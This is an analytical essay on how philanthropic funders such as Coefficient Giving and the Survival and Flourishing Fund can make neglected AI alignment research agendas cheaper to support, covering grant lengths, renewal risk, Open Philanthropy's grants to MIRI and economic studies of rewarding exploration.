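# How philanthropic funders can make neglected AI alignment agendas cheaper to back

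## Why neglected alignment agendas are costly to back

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend, including when a system is too capable for those people to check its work directly. AI companies pay for a good deal of this research, governments pay for some, and philanthropists pay for much of the rest. Philanthropic money matters most for work that isn't tied to a product.

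Unpopular lines of research cost both the researcher and the funder more than popular ones do, so the way a funder gives money matters most for them. A funder can commit money for years at a time, reserve part of its budget for unpopular ideas, let one enthusiastic evaluator fund work the others would pass over, or give a budget to someone closer to the research. It can also cover the gap between two grants and withdraw slowly when it leaves a field.

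### Agendas and neglect

Alignment researchers disagree about both what the problem is and how to solve it. An agenda is a line of research, pursued over years, with its own view of the problem and its own methods. Most agendas today are empirical. Researchers take an existing language model, look for ways it misbehaves, and measure whether some training method or monitoring system helps. A few agendas start from something other than an existing model.

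Researchers in agent foundations study mathematical questions about agents in general, regardless of what the agents run on. These include what it means for a system to have a goal and how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. The related learning-theoretic agenda uses tools from computational learning theory, the mathematics of how well a learner can do with limited data and computing time. Its researchers want to prove that an agent of a given type, in any environment from a given class, will do at most a stated amount worse than the best available policy. A small group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), works on this agenda.

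Developmental interpretability is closer to the mainstream. Most interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a neural network after it has been trained. Researchers in developmental interpretability study the network during training and look for the moments when its internal structure changes. They draw on singular learning theory, which covers statistical models in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior. The main organization working on this agenda is Timaeus, a nonprofit that started in 2023.

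A neglected agenda is one with few researchers and little money relative to the chance, in the view of some informed people, that it matters. Calling an agenda neglected does not mean it is good, since it may lack money because it is bad. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, uses a simpler measure to compare whole causes, which is how much philanthropic money each already attracts. This works for comparing lead poisoning with malaria, but it works less well for comparing agendas, because hopeless ideas also attract no money.

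Few people work on agent foundations. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025, counted 68 active organizations doing technical AI safety work, with the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff. The three active groups labeled "agent foundations" (Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one) had eight people between them, or 1.3 percent of the total. Another organization, Timaeus, also had eight. The survey lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit most closely associated with agent foundations, with ten technical researchers and a closure date of 2024, and a separate list includes it as an advocacy organization.

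These counts are rough. The survey's list of organizations came from web searches and an AI research tool, and headcounts were estimated from the organizations' websites. One commenter objected that this measures employment at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, and so misses academics. It also misses independent researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants for research led by John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor and for the Eisenstat Research Program. All of this work is in or close to agent foundations, and none of it is in the survey. But even if the count of eight were tripled, agent foundations would still have fewer than one in twenty-five of the field's technical researchers.

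### Who pays for the field

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, and its older grants carry that name. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving explained the change by saying it wanted to help many more donors, and it turned its program areas into funds that others can pay into. The change has made less difference in AI safety than the new name suggests. Outside donors had given more than $300 million on its recommendation by the time it was renamed, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of this went to global health.

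Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. An outside count of its public grants puts the 2025 total nearer $400 million, but that count includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general.

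The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes grant recommendations and draws mainly on the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns about $29 million of that to AI. For 2026, SFF plans to give $20–40 million, including three separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Without those rounds, the main round and its two side tracks come to $14–28 million, which is below the 2025 total. SFF may give more than planned, as it did in 2025, when it had expected to give $10–20 million.

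Longview Philanthropy mostly advises large donors. Its Frontier AI Fund, a private pool, raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organizations between December 2024 and September 2025. Manifund, a platform where grants are public and individuals can direct their own budgets, made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000 and totaling about $6 million. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, many of them to individuals.

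| Funder | 2025 | 2026 plan or pace | What the figures rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Its own figures; technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | about $350M | Staff figure for all its causes; 2026 extrapolated from the first half |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250M | Outside estimate; includes biosecurity and cybersecurity |
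| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30M | about $100M | Outside estimate for 2025; its own plan for 2026, probably all causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $29M | $14–28M | AI share of its own total; its own plan without the theme rounds |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | about $20M | Its own program figure; outside estimate |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $10M a year | no figure | $30M raised over three years |
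| Manifund | about $6M | about $6M | Outside estimate |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $3M a year | no figure | Outside estimate; no recent payout report |

The 2025 figures total roughly $500 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 percent. That total counts some money twice because these funders give to one another, and Longview's figure covers more than AI. Coefficient Giving's share falls below 60 percent in the 2026 figures, though that depends heavily on the extrapolation for Longview and the guess for the OpenAI Foundation.

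Most of the growth is in large grants from large funders. The funds where a lone researcher might apply seem to be doing less well. The Long-Term Future Fund is in transition and warns of delays. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which more than 2,000 donors supported, has stopped taking new donations, although it was unlikely to fund obscure mathematics anyway because it preferred "legible" work. However, a new fund called Lightcone Commons plans to run SFF's procedure four times a year, with its first recommendations due on 23 October 2026.

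### Why one funder's judgment matters so much

In a field with ten funders of similar size, an applicant rejected by one can apply to the other nine. When a single organization controls most of the money, its rejection limits how large an agenda can grow, even if smaller funders keep the work going.

A funder can make this judgment about the field as a whole, with no particular agenda in mind. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says its technical safety team concluded in early 2025 that the main bottleneck was now funding and talent rather than a lack of useful research paradigms. The team published a detailed call for proposals in its priority directions, and its giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The team's conclusion was reasonable for empirical work on language models. But the case for agent foundations rests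 on the claim that the field still lacks the right paradigm, so its researchers were asking for money from a budget based on a premise they reject.

That judgment also affects money beyond the funder's own budget. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, reported that the organization was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. So Coefficient Giving may well help judge a larger share of AI safety grants than it funds.

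A refusal from Coefficient Giving is also hard to interpret. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. In the comments under the recruitment post, its staff member listed other reasons why a group it likes might still be short of money. The group may be seeking other donors on purpose, may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or may be waiting because nobody has had time to get to it. Another donor who sees only the funding gap cannot tell whether one of these reasons explains it or Coefficient Giving thought the research was weak.

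Concentrated funding also has advantages. A dominant funder that changes its mind can end an agenda's neglect at once, as suggested by Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to scale up rigorous alignment research. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so an applicant with an unusual proposal has fewer people to convince.

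The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) provides a second opinion, on a much smaller scale. Its 2025 recommendations for CORAL, the Agent Foundations Field Network and the independent researchers named above total about $1.67 million. That is nearly 5 percent of SFF's round, a generous share for so few people, but less than half of one percent of what Coefficient Giving committed that year. SFF recommended $276,000 for Timaeus, including a $206,000 matching pledge that pays out only if other donors also give. The size of SFF's budget partly limited that amount. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates adding $15 million to the budget, in which case Timaeus would receive another $450,000.

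### What it costs the researcher

Renewal risk is the chance that no further grant follows the current one, whatever the quality of the work, and it compounds with each renewal. An agenda that needs five years and is funded by one-year grants needs four renewals. If each succeeds with probability 0.8 (a number chosen only for illustration), the chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

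Funders have good reasons not to guarantee renewal. Longview Philanthropy investigates each project again before deciding whether to renew its grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tells applicants that an earlier grant does not guarantee another, and that the recommenders who evaluate applications change every round. A round takes six to eight months, so a researcher with a year of funding has to reapply within the first few months, usually with little to show. A researcher without an institution also has to find a charity willing to receive the grant, because SFF does not recommend grants directly to individuals.

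Renewal risk matters more because the researchers' alternatives are poor. Someone who has spent three years proving theorems about idealized agents has less career capital, meaning skills, publications and contacts that other employers value. A company that trains language models will tend to prefer a colleague who spent those years running experiments on such models. The difference in pay can be very large. Coefficient Giving notes that some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year in safety roles at large AI companies.

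Researchers who join a neglected agenda may also have no employer to return to. When MIRI's technical team closed, the survey's remaining agent foundations groups had eight positions between them, all presumably occupied. This risk can differ greatly between agendas with equally few people. Developmental interpretability carries less of it because its researchers can present themselves as interpretability researchers, a category in which the same survey counts ten groups and 122 people, including a team of 40 at Anthropic.

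The researcher's last problem is dependence on one funder. Besides the quality of the research, they have to worry that the funder will change strategy, a program officer will leave, or a donor will lose interest. Diversifying would help, but money from anyone else is scarcer, as Coefficient Giving's staff member conceded in the May 2026 discussion.

### What it costs the funder

Few people can judge work on a neglected agenda, and most of those who can are working on it, hope to, or have publicly given up on it. Where goals are hard to measure, Coefficient Giving relies on qualitative comparison and the judgment of its program officers. An officer can ask a dozen independent experts about a familiar agenda, but there may not be a dozen for the learning-theoretic agenda.

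Limited staff time also discourages grantmakers from backing small, neglected agendas. A new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The $140,000 that SFF recommended for CORAL is less than half a percent of that. Understanding CORAL's mathematics probably takes longer than assessing a $5 million proposal from a well-known laboratory, so a sensible grantmaker will assess the laboratory's proposal instead, even if they have nothing against CORAL.

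A commenter who has served as an SFF evaluator found the shortage puzzling. SFF brings in temporary evaluators who look around for a month or two and then allocate millions on common-sense grounds, and the commenter asked why Coefficient Giving could not do the same. The reply was that Coefficient Giving already supported many SFF grantees, that it sometimes had private information that made it less keen, and that most of the new staff time would go into strategy and "active grantmaking", where the funder identifies a gap, designs a project to fill it and recruits a founder. The author's team had closed an open call for proposals to make room for this work. The shift may well be right for gaps the funder can see, but it hurts agendas that nobody on the staff believes in yet, because they would usually reach the funder through an open call.

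Foundations get slow feedback on their choices, and one that keeps choosing badly can go on for decades, whereas a company would run out of money. Coefficient Giving cites the training program now called MATS as an early bet that succeeded. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to the program, then a side project of some students. The first cohort had five fellows, and the program now takes around 100 at a time. But a success picked in hindsight doesn't show how often such bets fail. A funder can also count a training program's graduates within a year or two, while a theory of agency may produce nothing that outsiders can assess for ten years.

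Grants can embarrass a funder, too. One commenter on the recruitment post said Open Philanthropy's old grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight. That grant went to a prominent organization, and most people could follow the rationale at the time. A failed grant for obscure mathematics would have fewer defenders, which gives a cautious grantmaker a reason to avoid funding such work that is unrelated to its expected value.

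Finally, a funder that commits money to a project's fourth year cannot spend it on something better that appears in the second. This matters more to a funder that expects events to move fast. Coefficient Giving thinks that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and that money an organization receives today is worth more than money it receives two years from now. Although it adds that most of its work would also be worth doing on long timelines, an agenda that needs a decade to mature still starts at a disadvantage.

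### Which tool addresses which cost

The tools mostly shift burdens between the funder and the researcher. A three-year grant reduces the researcher's renewal risk but ties up the funder's money. A funder who gives a budget to someone else saves staff time but loses control over how the money is spent.

| Tool | Cost it should reduce | Whose cost | Price of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year grants | Renewal risk | Researcher's | More of the funder's money tied up |
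| Portfolio share for neglected work | Reputational risk of any one failure; pressure to prefer safe proposals | Funder's | Some of the share may go to weak work |
| Processes that let a minority of evaluators fund something | Little shared expertise to judge the work | Funder's | Grants that most evaluators would not have made |
| Regranting | Little expertise and little staff time | Funder's | Less control over each grant |
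| Bridge funding | Short runway between grants | Researcher's | Money for work that may end anyway |
| Exit grants | Dependence on one funder | Researcher's | Money for work the funder has decided to leave |

The table does not include lost career capital. No grant can make three years of unfashionable theory look better to an AI company, though a longer or larger one can compensate the researcher for the loss. Exit grants promise support at the end of the work, so they affect a researcher's decision to start only if the researcher believes the promise.

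## Multi-year grants in alignment research

A multi-year grant reduces renewal risk because the funder decides at the start whether to fund the later years. The funder commits to an amount and a term, attaches conditions, and decides whether and when someone will review the work before the term ends.

Funders can set a grant's length separately from its size. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes a grant of $2.4 million over four years to a mainstream academic laboratory. Open Philanthropy also gave $100,000 over two years to AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about advanced AI.

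The conditions on a grant matter a great deal for a neglected agenda. An organization can spend general support on any of its work, including an agenda the funder didn't assess. A restricted grant pays for a named project or team, which protects the agenda but makes it harder for the researchers to drop an idea that isn't working. Some grants also depend on other donors. For example, MIRI could collect a $1.6 million grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) only by raising the same amount elsewhere (MIRI, 2025).

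Reviews can be light. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis, 2018) described Open Philanthropy's usual practice as an informal phone call about every six months. Staff used what they learned in deciding whether to renew. For a renewal, the investigator skipped the first stage of approval, went back to the questions from the original investigation and scored their own earlier predictions. A procedure like this makes frequent renewals less work for the funder, but the grantee still has to wait for an answer.

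### A signed grant and an expected renewal

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year and wrote that there was a "strong chance" of renewal. MIRI (2016) repeated the phrase when it announced the grant. It hoped to double its research team again, and its growth plans assumed that other donors would keep giving too.

Open Philanthropy did renew its support, but beforehand it had offered only a strong chance of renewal, and only for the next year. An organization cannot promise a new employee a salary on that basis. Open Philanthropy also said it was unlikely to still be renewing its support two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case for the research. Some people in the field advise grantees to discount such assurances heavily.

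A signed grant can survive the loss of a co-funder. In April 2020, MIRI (2020) announced a two-year, $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy, including $1.46 million through a partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform BitMEX. Open Philanthropy ended the partnership after Delo faced legal charges. It explained in an update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky, 2019) that its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had supplied all the money for the affected grants. MIRI's grant stayed the same size. If MIRI had only been expecting a renewal, Open Philanthropy could have reduced the amount without breaking a commitment.

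An organization can also protect itself by saving. MIRI tries to keep at least two years of spending in reserve, so it can hire people and start long projects without first securing the next grant. This reserve works much like a multi-year grant. A lone researcher on a one-year grant can't save like this, because the grant has to cover that year's living expenses.

### How renewal risk adds up

If each renewal succeeds with probability 0.7, a researcher on one-year grants has a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴) of being funded for five years, because that requires four renewals. A three-year grant followed by a two-year grant requires only one, so the chance is 70 percent.

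The average number of funded years also rises, from about 2.8 with one-year grants (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴) to 4.4 with a three-year grant followed by a two-year one (3 + 0.7 × 2).

This calculation assumes that the risk comes from the decision itself and does not depend on how long the researcher has waited for it. That is roughly true of risks such as an unlucky choice of evaluators or a tight budget that month. Other risks, such as a program officer leaving, grow with time, whether or not a grant is up for renewal.

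Suppose instead that the funder has a 30 percent chance each year of losing interest for good. The chance that it is still interested after three years is 0.7³, or 34 percent. A researcher relying on a three-year grant followed by a two-year one therefore has the same chance of being funded for all five years.

| Schedule | Renewals needed | Chance of five funded years if the 30% risk comes with each decision | Same chance if the 30% risk comes with each year |
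|---|---|---|---|
| Five one-year grants | 4 | 24% | 24% |
| Three years, then two | 1 | 70% | 34% |
| One five-year grant | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The longer schedule is better in both cases, but its advantage is much smaller when the funder's interest fades over time. A researcher who worries about arbitrary decisions gains a lot from having fewer of them. For a researcher who worries that the funder will change strategy, security depends on how many years the funder has already committed to.

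### What the funder gives up

A funder that commits for three years can't move the money if it gets new evidence. Suppose it plans to spend $1 million a year on a project that has a 30 percent chance of being worthless, and after the first year the funder will know for certain whether it is. One-year grants would let the funder stop then and save $2 million if the project is worthless, so committing for three years costs 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000, on average, which is a fifth of the grant.

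Slow feedback makes neglected agendas hard to assess, but it also makes multi-year commitments to them cheaper. When early evidence is weak, a funder loses less by giving up the option to stop. If the first year reveals nothing about whether a project is worthless, the option to stop after that year is worth nothing. If the evidence is misleading, annual reviews will also end some good projects.

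Open Philanthropy's experience suggests that funders often learn little about a grant in a year. Davis wrote that its early grants rarely produced clear lessons or results, and that most grantees doing field-building, policy or advocacy neither clearly succeeded nor clearly failed during a grant. Technical research may be easier to judge than advocacy, but Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that it could best assess most of its doubts about MIRI over more than a year.

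Evidence from outside the project can arrive much faster. In a year, a funder may learn little about a theory of agency but a great deal about how soon powerful AI systems will exist. Researchers on the agenda accept that timelines matter. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, thinks that agent foundations, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. A funder that expects its view of timelines to change within three years therefore has reason to keep its commitments short, even if the researchers will have nothing to show by then.

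A multi-year commitment stops a funder from giving less than it promised, but the funder can still add money during the term, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI in 2019.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy made four general-support grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, totaling about $14.6 million, and published its reasons for them. These grants are the best-documented case of a large alignment funder making a multi-year commitment to research it doubted.

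| Awarded | Amount | Term | Average per year | How Open Philanthropy chose the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5M | To signal qualified support |
| October 2017 | $3.75M | 3 years | $1.25M | To cover about half of MIRI's budget, with earlier support |
| February 2019 | $2.65M | 2 years | $1.33M | Combined judgments of a committee; includes money added in November 2019 |
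| 2020 | $7.70M | 2 years | $3.85M | Combined judgments of the same committee |

In 2016, Open Philanthropy organized an extensive review of MIRI's research because it found the work especially hard to evaluate. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months, all from its agent foundations agenda. Four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed four of them, with two advisors on each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed papers. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

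The fifth result was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

Most reviewers thought the papers were technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One paper was an exception, and another received very mixed reviews. In Open Philanthropy's summary, its advisors thought the total output was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors also broadly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

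MIRI had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were only weak evidence against the research, but Open Philanthropy then had no good way to tell whether the research was going well. It didn't see a compelling alternative to the methods it was using.

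Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI between nothing and $1.5 million a year. At the top of that range, it would probably have committed to two years, and MIRI could have hired four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 for one year because it had reservations about the research. It still made a grant because it wasn't sure of its own assessment, and few people were clearly qualified to make a better one. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisors. Open Philanthropy also valued having people in the field who approached the problem differently, and wanted to recognize MIRI's early work in describing the problem.

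**The three-year grant of 2017.** A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

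On balance, the opinions of Open Philanthropy's advisors still left it doubting the value of MIRI's research. But it had become more convinced that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. This weaker claim is the right kind for funding a neglected agenda, because a funder can think an agenda is worth a small part of its budget without expecting the agenda to succeed.

Open Philanthropy multiplied its annual support for MIRI by two and a half and tripled the term, largely because one more expert had read one result. It already knew about that result during the 2016 review. If it had not found this reviewer, or had found one a year later, MIRI's funding could have been very different.

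Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* added $2.65 million over two years while the 2017 grant still had more than a year to run. Open Philanthropy's view of the pros and cons was basically unchanged, but a committee now set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy used the same committee for the $7.7 million grant in 2020 and again reported no basic change in its view. MIRI expected the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 money to provide $4.38 million a year for two years, about 60 percent of its predicted budgets.

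MIRI therefore knew about its next grant before its 2017 and 2019 grants ended. Such overlap gives a grantee security that the stated length of a grant doesn't show. A researcher with two months of funding left and no new grant is no safer if the current grant was for three years rather than one.

### MIRI's verdict on its research

Eight months after announcing the 2020 grant, MIRI gave up on the main research it had pursued since 2017. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. They stopped partly because progress seemed too slow given how soon they expected artificial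 general intelligence.

This verdict concerned different research from the agent foundations agenda that the reviewers had assessed. In 2017 MIRI moved its main focus to new directions, which Bourgon (2024) called "engineering-heavy" in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. The project Soares described aimed to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual machine learning methods. MIRI kept most of this work private. Open Philanthropy justified the three-year grant mainly with a review of logical induction, but MIRI was already turning to other work, which general support allowed it to do.

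Some work on agent foundations continued alongside the new directions. In the same 2020 update, MIRI named two pieces of public research as the year's most interesting. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a framework for reasoning when all of an agent's hypotheses may be false. Open Philanthropy's grants helped pay for the organization that produced both, so they contributed to some results even though the main project failed.

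MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, and in 2023 it shifted toward policy and communications. In June 2024, it announced that it was parting with its agent foundations team (MIRI, 2024). Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the team as an independent group, with MIRI providing legal and administrative support and holding money restricted to the team's work, but decided against it.

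### What the long grants bought

The case shows that a large funder can make a long commitment while still doubting the research. It also shows that general support can sustain an organization without protecting a particular research agenda. MIRI told donors in 2025 that generous support in 2020 and 2021, not all of it from Open Philanthropy, had let it go six years without a fundraiser. That support did not give its agent foundations researchers the same security.

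Abram Demski, one of those researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet secured funding. Much of his research time in the first half of 2024 had gone to the process that led to the team's closure, and later to grant applications and job searches. A commenter under *MIRI's June 2024 newsletter* (2024) wrote that the former MIRI researchers still had no institutional home. The Agent Foundations Field Network had applied to SFF on behalf of several of them and received relatively little.

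A five-year grant to an organization protects a researcher only while the organization keeps them on. A funder who wants to protect the agenda itself would have to restrict the money to a team, or let the researchers take it with them if they leave. The drawback is that the organization can't redirect the money when it loses faith in the work, and MIRI's leaders might have been right to lose faith.

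We can't tell from this case whether longer grants improve research. Open Philanthropy increased the amount and the term together, MIRI changed agendas at about the same time, and nobody can observe what MIRI would have done with one-year grants. Economists have studied the effect of grant length in biomedicine by comparing investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who have long awards, with similar scientists on shorter grants.

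Annual grants might not have saved Open Philanthropy much. In December 2019, MIRI was still reporting steady progress on its new directions, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. At an annual review before then, Open Philanthropy would have had little public evidence for stopping. The second year of the 2020 grant was the commitment most exposed to the bad news. If Open Philanthropy had signed for only one year, it could have reconsidered roughly $4 million after MIRI announced its verdict. It might have paid anyway, since MIRI was looking for a new plan and Open Philanthropy had never valued MIRI for its research alone.

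Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat have since joined a new agent foundations team at Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds. Gillen, who is also on the team, expects it to continue research in the spirit of the MIRI team. Meanwhile, MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. By then MIRI worked mostly on communications and governance and did only a small amount of technical alignment research, so the money didn't vindicate the research that Open Philanthropy had paid for.

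### Grant lengths now on offer

Individuals can apply to Coefficient Giving's career development and transition funding program, which is for people who want careers in reducing risks from AI or biological catastrophes. Coefficient Giving accepts applications at any time and tries to review them within six weeks. In May 2026 it began evaluating them jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs related grant programs, but Coefficient Giving continued to make the final decisions.

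According to a staff member's account from before the name change, these grants are one-off by default and most last less than a year. PhD programs are the main exception. When the program supports independent research, staff sometimes tell the recipient that a renewal is unlikely. The staff member thought short grants were reasonable because most recipients could probably find a paid position within a year.

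That reasoning suits someone retraining for a common kind of job. It works less well for someone entering an agenda with only a handful of jobs, where the grant may run out long before a position opens. Staff are at least honest when they say they don't expect to renew. This lets a researcher plan for the end of the grant, but the researcher may well decide to choose a different agenda.

Doctoral students can get much longer terms. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, with applications due in November 2025. The fellowship funds students for five years, with a possible extension. At universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, it covers tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, and adds $10,000 for expenses such as travel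 and computing. The five-year term reduces renewal risk and gives students enough time to develop a theory. They also leave with a doctorate that other employers recognize, which reduces the loss of career capital.

The university does some of the funder's work here by admitting the student and supervising the research. That helps a funder who can't judge the mathematics, but it shuts out people whose agenda has no academic sponsor. The Institute's postdoctoral fellowship explicitly requires applicants to name a mentor at the host institution, typically a professor, who promises in writing to support the research, according to Harvard University's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*.

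A job can replace a long grant for an experienced researcher outside a university. Resolution's agent foundations team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later. Researchers on salary there don't have to apply for their own grants, but as at MIRI, they depend on an employer that may change its mind about their agenda. Resolution focuses mainly on automating alignment research, and Gillen expects the team to disagree at times with other parts of the organization about which research matters most.

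## What studies of longer research grants found

Most arguments for long research grants rest on the claim that if funders judge researchers early and often, the researchers will avoid risks and stick to methods that reliably produce something. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso worked out when this happens and how an employer or funder can avoid it. Economists have since tested parts of his argument on laboratory volunteers, leading biomedical scientists and a large sample of American professors. These groups differ from alignment researchers in important ways.

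### Why exploration needs patience

Manso's model has two periods, and a worker either succeeds or fails in each. The worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success or a new method whose chance is unknown. The new method looks worse at the start, but one success makes it look better than the conventional method. The worker should therefore keep using the new method if it succeeds in the first period and switch to the conventional method if it fails.

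The conventional method has a chance p of success. The new method's expected chance is q at first and r after one success, where q < p < r. Using the conventional method twice produces 2p successes on average. Trying the new method first, and switching back if it fails, produces q + qr + (1 − q)p. Trying the new method first is therefore at least as good when q ≥ p / (1 + r − p), which can be true even though q is smaller than p.

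Suppose the conventional method works half the time. The new method has a 50 percent chance of being good, in which case it works 80 percent of the time, and otherwise it never works. Then q is 0.4 and r is 0.8. On average, exploring yields 0.1 fewer successes in the first period and 0.12 more in the second, so it is barely worthwhile. With five periods, the 0.12 gain would recur in each of the last four, for a net gain of 0.38 successes. Manso's general point is that a new method is more worth trying when there is longer to use what the worker learns, or when a whole team can use it.

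The employer can't see which method the worker is using, or whether the worker is making any effort, so the employer has to base pay on successes and failures alone. The cheapest pay scheme that gets the worker to explore pays nothing for early success, because the conventional method is more likely to succeed at first and a reward would push the worker toward it. The employer instead pays for success in the second period, even when it follows a failure.

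Sometimes the employer should pay for an early failure. In the example, a worker who explores is 1.2 times as likely to fail in the first period as one who uses the conventional method, and 1.28 times as likely to succeed twice. Two successes are the better sign of exploration, so the employer rewards those. When the new method is less likely to work, an early failure can be the better sign, which Manso calls radical exploration. Paying for failure tempts the worker to do nothing, so the employer must also reward later success.

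All this requires a commitment beyond the current period. An employer who can promise pay only for the current period has to reward either early success, which favors the conventional method, or early failure, which favors doing nothing. Manso proves that a series of short contracts works as well as a long one if the employer wants the conventional method, but costs more if the employer wants exploration. If the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will get the worker to explore. This is the formal argument for giving one multi-year grant instead of a series of one-year grants.

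Manso found that the threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages idleness but also makes the conventional method more attractive. The threat hurts exploration when the worker is tempted by the conventional method, but can encourage it when the main worry is that the worker won't make an effort.

Unlike these contracts, a research grant usually pays the same whatever the result. Rewards for late success have to come from elsewhere, such as a renewal, a bigger budget or a better job. A long grant with nothing to follow it provides tolerance for failure but not the reward for late success that Manso also recommends.

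### A laboratory test

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory with a computer game at Harvard Business School. Each participant ran a lemonade stand for 20 periods and chose its location, its prices, and the lemonade's color, sugar content and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and said he had never tried another location. The best location was the school, but a participant who moved there had to change at least two other things just to match the old profits.

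Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | Participants | Share of choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | Participants at the best location in period 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Same, but the game ends after period 10 if profits are low | 71 | 47% | 45% |
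| Same, with a payment if the game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

Participants did best when they earned nothing for the first ten periods and half the profits afterwards. They also made the highest average profits across the whole game, 111 francs (the game's currency) per period, compared with 102 for the fixed-wage group and 96 for the group with a share of all profits. People with a share of all profits tended to fine-tune the old recipe. People on a fixed wage explored somewhat more, but only 55 percent of them kept careful track of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of the best group.

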